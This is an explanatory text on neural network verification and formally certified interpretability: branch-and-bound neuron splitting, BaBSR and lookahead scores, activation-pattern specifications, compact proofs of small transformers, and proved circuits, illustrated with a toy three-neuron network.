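SHARPEN's search almost always failed on random neurons, as the simple edits did on random heads, but a stronger search might have succeeded. In the small network that predicted incomes, changing random neurons already reduced racial unfairness by 36 percent. The comparison shows that the scores help a search with limited time find repairs, which is what a repairer needs. To show that the selected neurons cause the fault, the researchers would also have to rule out equally good repairs elsewhere.

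## Using credit in specification and verification

A repaired network may pass every test and still not meet its specification. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, define verification as proving a statement of this form:

for every input x in the set C, the output f(x) lies in the set P.

For example, C might contain every picture that differs from a certain photograph of a stop sign by at most 1 percent in each pixel. P would then contain every output in which the logit for "stop sign" is the highest.

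Passing tests can't prove such a statement, because the network may still violate it on untested inputs. For example, suppose the specification for the repaired three-neuron network, y = h1 + h2 − 2 × h3, is that y must be 0 whenever h1 and h2 are equal. It passes when both are 0 and when both are 1. But when both are 0.5, h3 is 0 and y is 1.

### Scores and guarantees

Most credit scores are measured on particular inputs, so they have the same limitation as tests. In the original network, removing h1 doesn't change y at (1, 1) but lowers it by 1 at (1, 0). The average drop over all values of h1 and h2 between 0 and 1, weighted equally, is 1/3. None of these numbers limits what could happen at an input we didn't measure.

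For all h1 and h2 between 0 and 1, we can prove that y is also between 0 and 1. We can also prove that removing h1 always lowers y by the smaller of h1 and 1 − h2, so h1's credit score is always between 0 and 1.

We can't tell from the guarantee about y which neuron produced the output. If we remove h1, y equals h2 and still lies between 0 and 1. If we remove h3 instead, y can reach 2. The upper limit therefore depends on h3, even though most methods give it negative credit.

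### Proof by cases

To prove that y stays between 0 and 1, a verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) might start with the range of each part. The sum h1 + h2 is between 0 and 2, and h3 is between 0 and 1, so y must be between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too wide. The −1 comes from combining the lowest value of the sum with the highest value of h3, which never occur together.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If h3 is off, h1 + h2 is at most 1 and y equals that sum, so y is between 0 and 1. If h3 is on, y = h1 + h2 − (h1 + h2 − 1) = 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

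Branch-and-bound verification automates this for networks of ReLU neurons, the kind that compute max(0, x):

1. Calculate limits on the output for the current set of inputs, using a simplified version of the network.
2. If the limits satisfy the property, this case is finished. If some trial input violates the property, stop, because the property is false.
3. Otherwise, pick a neuron that might be either on or off, make one case for each, and go back to step 1 for both.

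A verifier may face up to 2ⁿ cases when n neurons are uncertain, so it needs to pick neurons that let it finish without checking every case. Liang and colleagues hoped that credit scores would help with verification. Verifiers do use scores to pick neurons, but those scores don't measure credit.

### Credit for making a proof difficult

Suppose a neuron's input z can be anything from −1 to 1. The simplified network replaces the neuron's exact output, max(0, z), with a range from max(0, z) up to the straight line (z + 1)/2. The gap is widest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the simplified network allows values up to 0.5. If the neuron's weight on the network's output is −2, this gap can make the verifier's lower bound on that output up to 1 too low.

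Whether it loses the full 1 depends on the rest of the network. For example, suppose y = 3|z| − 2 × max(0, z), which is never negative. The simplified version allows y = −1 at z = 0. If we split on the neuron, y is −3z when z is negative and z otherwise, so the lower bound rises by the full 1, from −1 to 0.

Bunel and colleagues estimate this improvement for every uncertain neuron in a single backward pass. For a neuron with no bias (the constant added to its input), whose input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, their score comes to

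score = u × |l| / (u − l) × size of the neuron's negative weight on the output.

Here that is ½ × 2 = 1. A neuron with a positive weight and no bias scores 0, because the simplified network's lower edge is already exact for it.

The full formula also accounts for the bias. In the repaired three-neuron network, h3 has an input between −1 and 1 and a weight of −2, like the neuron above, but its bias is −1 and its score is 0. This score is correct because the simplified network already gives the correct lower bound of 0 for y, and splitting on h3 can't raise it.

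A high score therefore means that uncertainty about a neuron is hindering the proof, not that the neuron contributes much to the output. The verifier can treat a neuron exactly if it is on for every input in C, so such a neuron gets no score, however much it adds to the output. A neuron that is off on every tested picture can still get a high score if the verifier can't rule out that it switches on for some input in C. The score also depends on C, because a smaller set of inputs leaves fewer neurons uncertain.

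Neurify, an older verifier, chose which neurons to split on by their gradients, which is closer to ordinary credit assignment. Bunel and colleagues compared it with their own method, BaBSR, on a network for handwritten digits, using properties that a general-purpose solver could settle within 100 seconds. Neurify and three other methods that split on neurons settled none of them in that time, while BaBSR did better than the general-purpose solver. The programs also calculated bounds differently, so the choice of neuron may not explain the whole difference.

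Like many credit scores, the BaBSR score is computed for one neuron at a time. If several neurons have nearly the same input, fixing one as on or off also determines the others, but the score doesn't account for this. Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSR performed poorly on networks they had built to have such neurons. It also seemed to become less reliable late in a search.

Newer verifiers check the estimates before relying on them, much as researchers use activation patching to check attribution patching. A method called filtered smart branching makes a shortlist with BaBSR's scores, tries each split on the list, and keeps the one that helps most. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try two splits in a row for the first few decisions, when a bad choice wastes the most work. In one version, they count how many other neurons each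 split settles. If it settles a neurons in one case and b in the other, the score is

a × b / (a + b + 1).

This favors balanced splits. Settling five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while settling nine in one case and a single neuron in the other scores about 0.8.

Adding lookahead to BaBSR's scores raised the number of difficult problems the verifier Marabou solved from 30 to 47, out of 235. It cut the time on one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66, but increased the time on an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5. In α,β-CROWN, a faster verifier that already used filtered smart branching, lookahead cut the time on problems that needed splitting by about 15 to 24 percent but led to hardly any new problems being solved.

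α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Those are the sizes of the problems set, not necessarily of the problems solved, and some of the properties for the largest network let only a single pixel change. The two image transformers in a benchmark devoted to that design had only about 70,000 parameters each, with two or three layers.

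Even a finished proof may not apply exactly to the network as it runs, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues checked every reported counterexample by running the network on fixed software, but they acknowledge that rounding can still determine the result when an output is extremely close to the limit.

### Specifications written in neurons

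Most specifications describe a small neighbourhood around a known input, such as slightly altered versions of one photograph. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, point out that the neighbourhoods that verifiers can handle are often too small to include any new test picture. A proof about such a neighbourhood therefore doesn't cover the inputs the network will receive in use.

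A specification can instead define the set of inputs by what happens inside the network. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does this with patterns that state which of certain neurons are on and which are off. The specification is that every input producing the pattern also produces the desired output. In the three-neuron network, "h3 is on" is such a pattern for the output y = 1, because y is 1 whenever h3 is on.

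*Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that finds candidate patterns by running a network on many inputs and recording which neurons are active and whether the output has the desired property. The tool then trains a decision tree to predict the property from which neurons are active. A rule learned this way fits the recorded inputs, but it becomes a guarantee only if a verifier proves it for all inputs that match the pattern. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* notes that such a proof may not be feasible for large networks.

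Geng, Le and colleagues collect their patterns from statistics on the activations for each class. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, they could verify a large region of inputs with patterns that still covered 84 percent of the data. The proofs remain hard. Lookahead helped Marabou most on a set of 235 problems with specifications of this kind, but Marabou still solved only a fifth of them.

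Shorter patterns are more useful because removing a neuron from a pattern removes a restriction, which can only enlarge the set of inputs that the proof covers. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents methods that search for the smallest pattern that is still enough to prove a network robust. Two of the methods call a verifier during the search. A faster one uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons the pattern needs, and calls the verifier only at the end.

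The paper suggests that the remaining neurons contribute to robustness. This is a form of credit, but it can leave out causes. When h1 and h2 are at most 1, h3 can't be on unless both are on. Adding h1 and h2 to the pattern would change nothing, so the smallest pattern contains only h3, even though h1 and h2 switched it on.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A verifier usually treats the network as a set of equations, without using any knowledge of the method the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues investigated whether understanding that method makes proofs shorter in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

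The models do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The researchers turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
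| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also use the details of how the head attends and copies | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

Testing amounts to proof in the first row because there are only 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million), few enough to test them all. The second proof takes about four million times less calculation and loses less than five percentage points. It works because attention averages the numbers in a sequence, so if the model is right on the simpler inputs built from those numbers, it must also be right on the sequence.

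The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation leaves out parts of the model. Mean ablation would replace those parts with their averages, but a proof has to hold even for the values that do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, and it is a much stricter test of an explanation. Among proofs that approximated the attention scores by a single pattern, the bounds were tighter for models where that approximation was more accurate.

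Requiring a proof may also be too strict for large networks. Suppose ten components each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1. If the errors are unrelated, they might typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated four matrices separately instead of approximating their product, the worst-case error grew by orders of magnitude and the bound became useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't accumulate.

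Later work used the approach to compare explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a new account of how small networks combine elements of a mathematical group led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier accounts. People still have to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper explores building proofs from features that another model has learned to extract.

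### Circuits with proofs

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance in that region.

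In the three-neuron network, the output is 1 for all inputs with h1 and h2 between 0.9 and 1. A circuit containing only h1, with the other neurons set to zero, outputs between 0.9 and 1 on the same inputs. The circuit passes with a tolerance of 0.1 and fails with one of 0.05, though a test at (1, 1) alone would have found no difference.

To build a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. They compared this with the same search using sample inputs instead of proofs. The components were neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. The input regions were small neighbourhoods around sample images.

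| Images | Components, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that agreed over the whole region | Components, proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most of them failed to match the network on some input very close to the images used to find them. Adding an average of one to three components fixed this. This is a good reason to use proofs where they are computationally feasible.

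These circuits were all tested with the remaining components set to zero. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works whichever values the other components take from inputs in a given region. For the three-neuron network at (1, 1), h1 alone gives the right output if h2 and h3 are set to zero. But if h2 and h3 take their values from the input (0, 1), which are 1 and 0, the output is 2. On the digits, only 58 percent of circuits found by setting the other components to zero passed this test, and 56 percent of those found by setting them to averages. The proved circuits had 17 neurons on average, compared with 20 for those found with zeros and 19 for those found with averages.

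A proof of agreement doesn't show that a circuit is the only one, or the smallest. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components in which removing any one breaks the circuit, but removing a particular two leaves a circuit that works. They prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. That condition can fail when the components outside the circuit are set to zero. For example, at (1, 1), h1 alone gives the right output of 1, but h1 and h2 without h3 give 2. Under some further assumptions, requiring agreement over both the inputs and the replacement values ensures that the condition holds.

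*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that this method and compact proofs still work only on small models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove narrower statements about transformers in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They calculate guaranteed limits on attention over a neighbourhood of an input, which can show, for example, whether the most-attended positions stay the same.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) can handle GPT-2 small because it offers a different guarantee, about how a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. The method runs an ordinary search such as EAP-IG on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components that nearly all the runs select. With the paper's usual settings for images, each subset leaves out about 60 percent of the examples, and a component has to appear with a probability above 95 percent.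 The method then guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one example wouldn't change the decision to include that component. Larger sets of examples allow guarantees against more changes.

On the task with John and Mary, this cut the number of connections in the circuit by 58 percent without reducing its accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover the circuit's behaviour on new inputs, and if the search makes the same mistake on every subset, the method will certify that mistake. Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits for single classes of pictures were 95 percent accurate, compared with 78 percent for the whole network. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100 percent.
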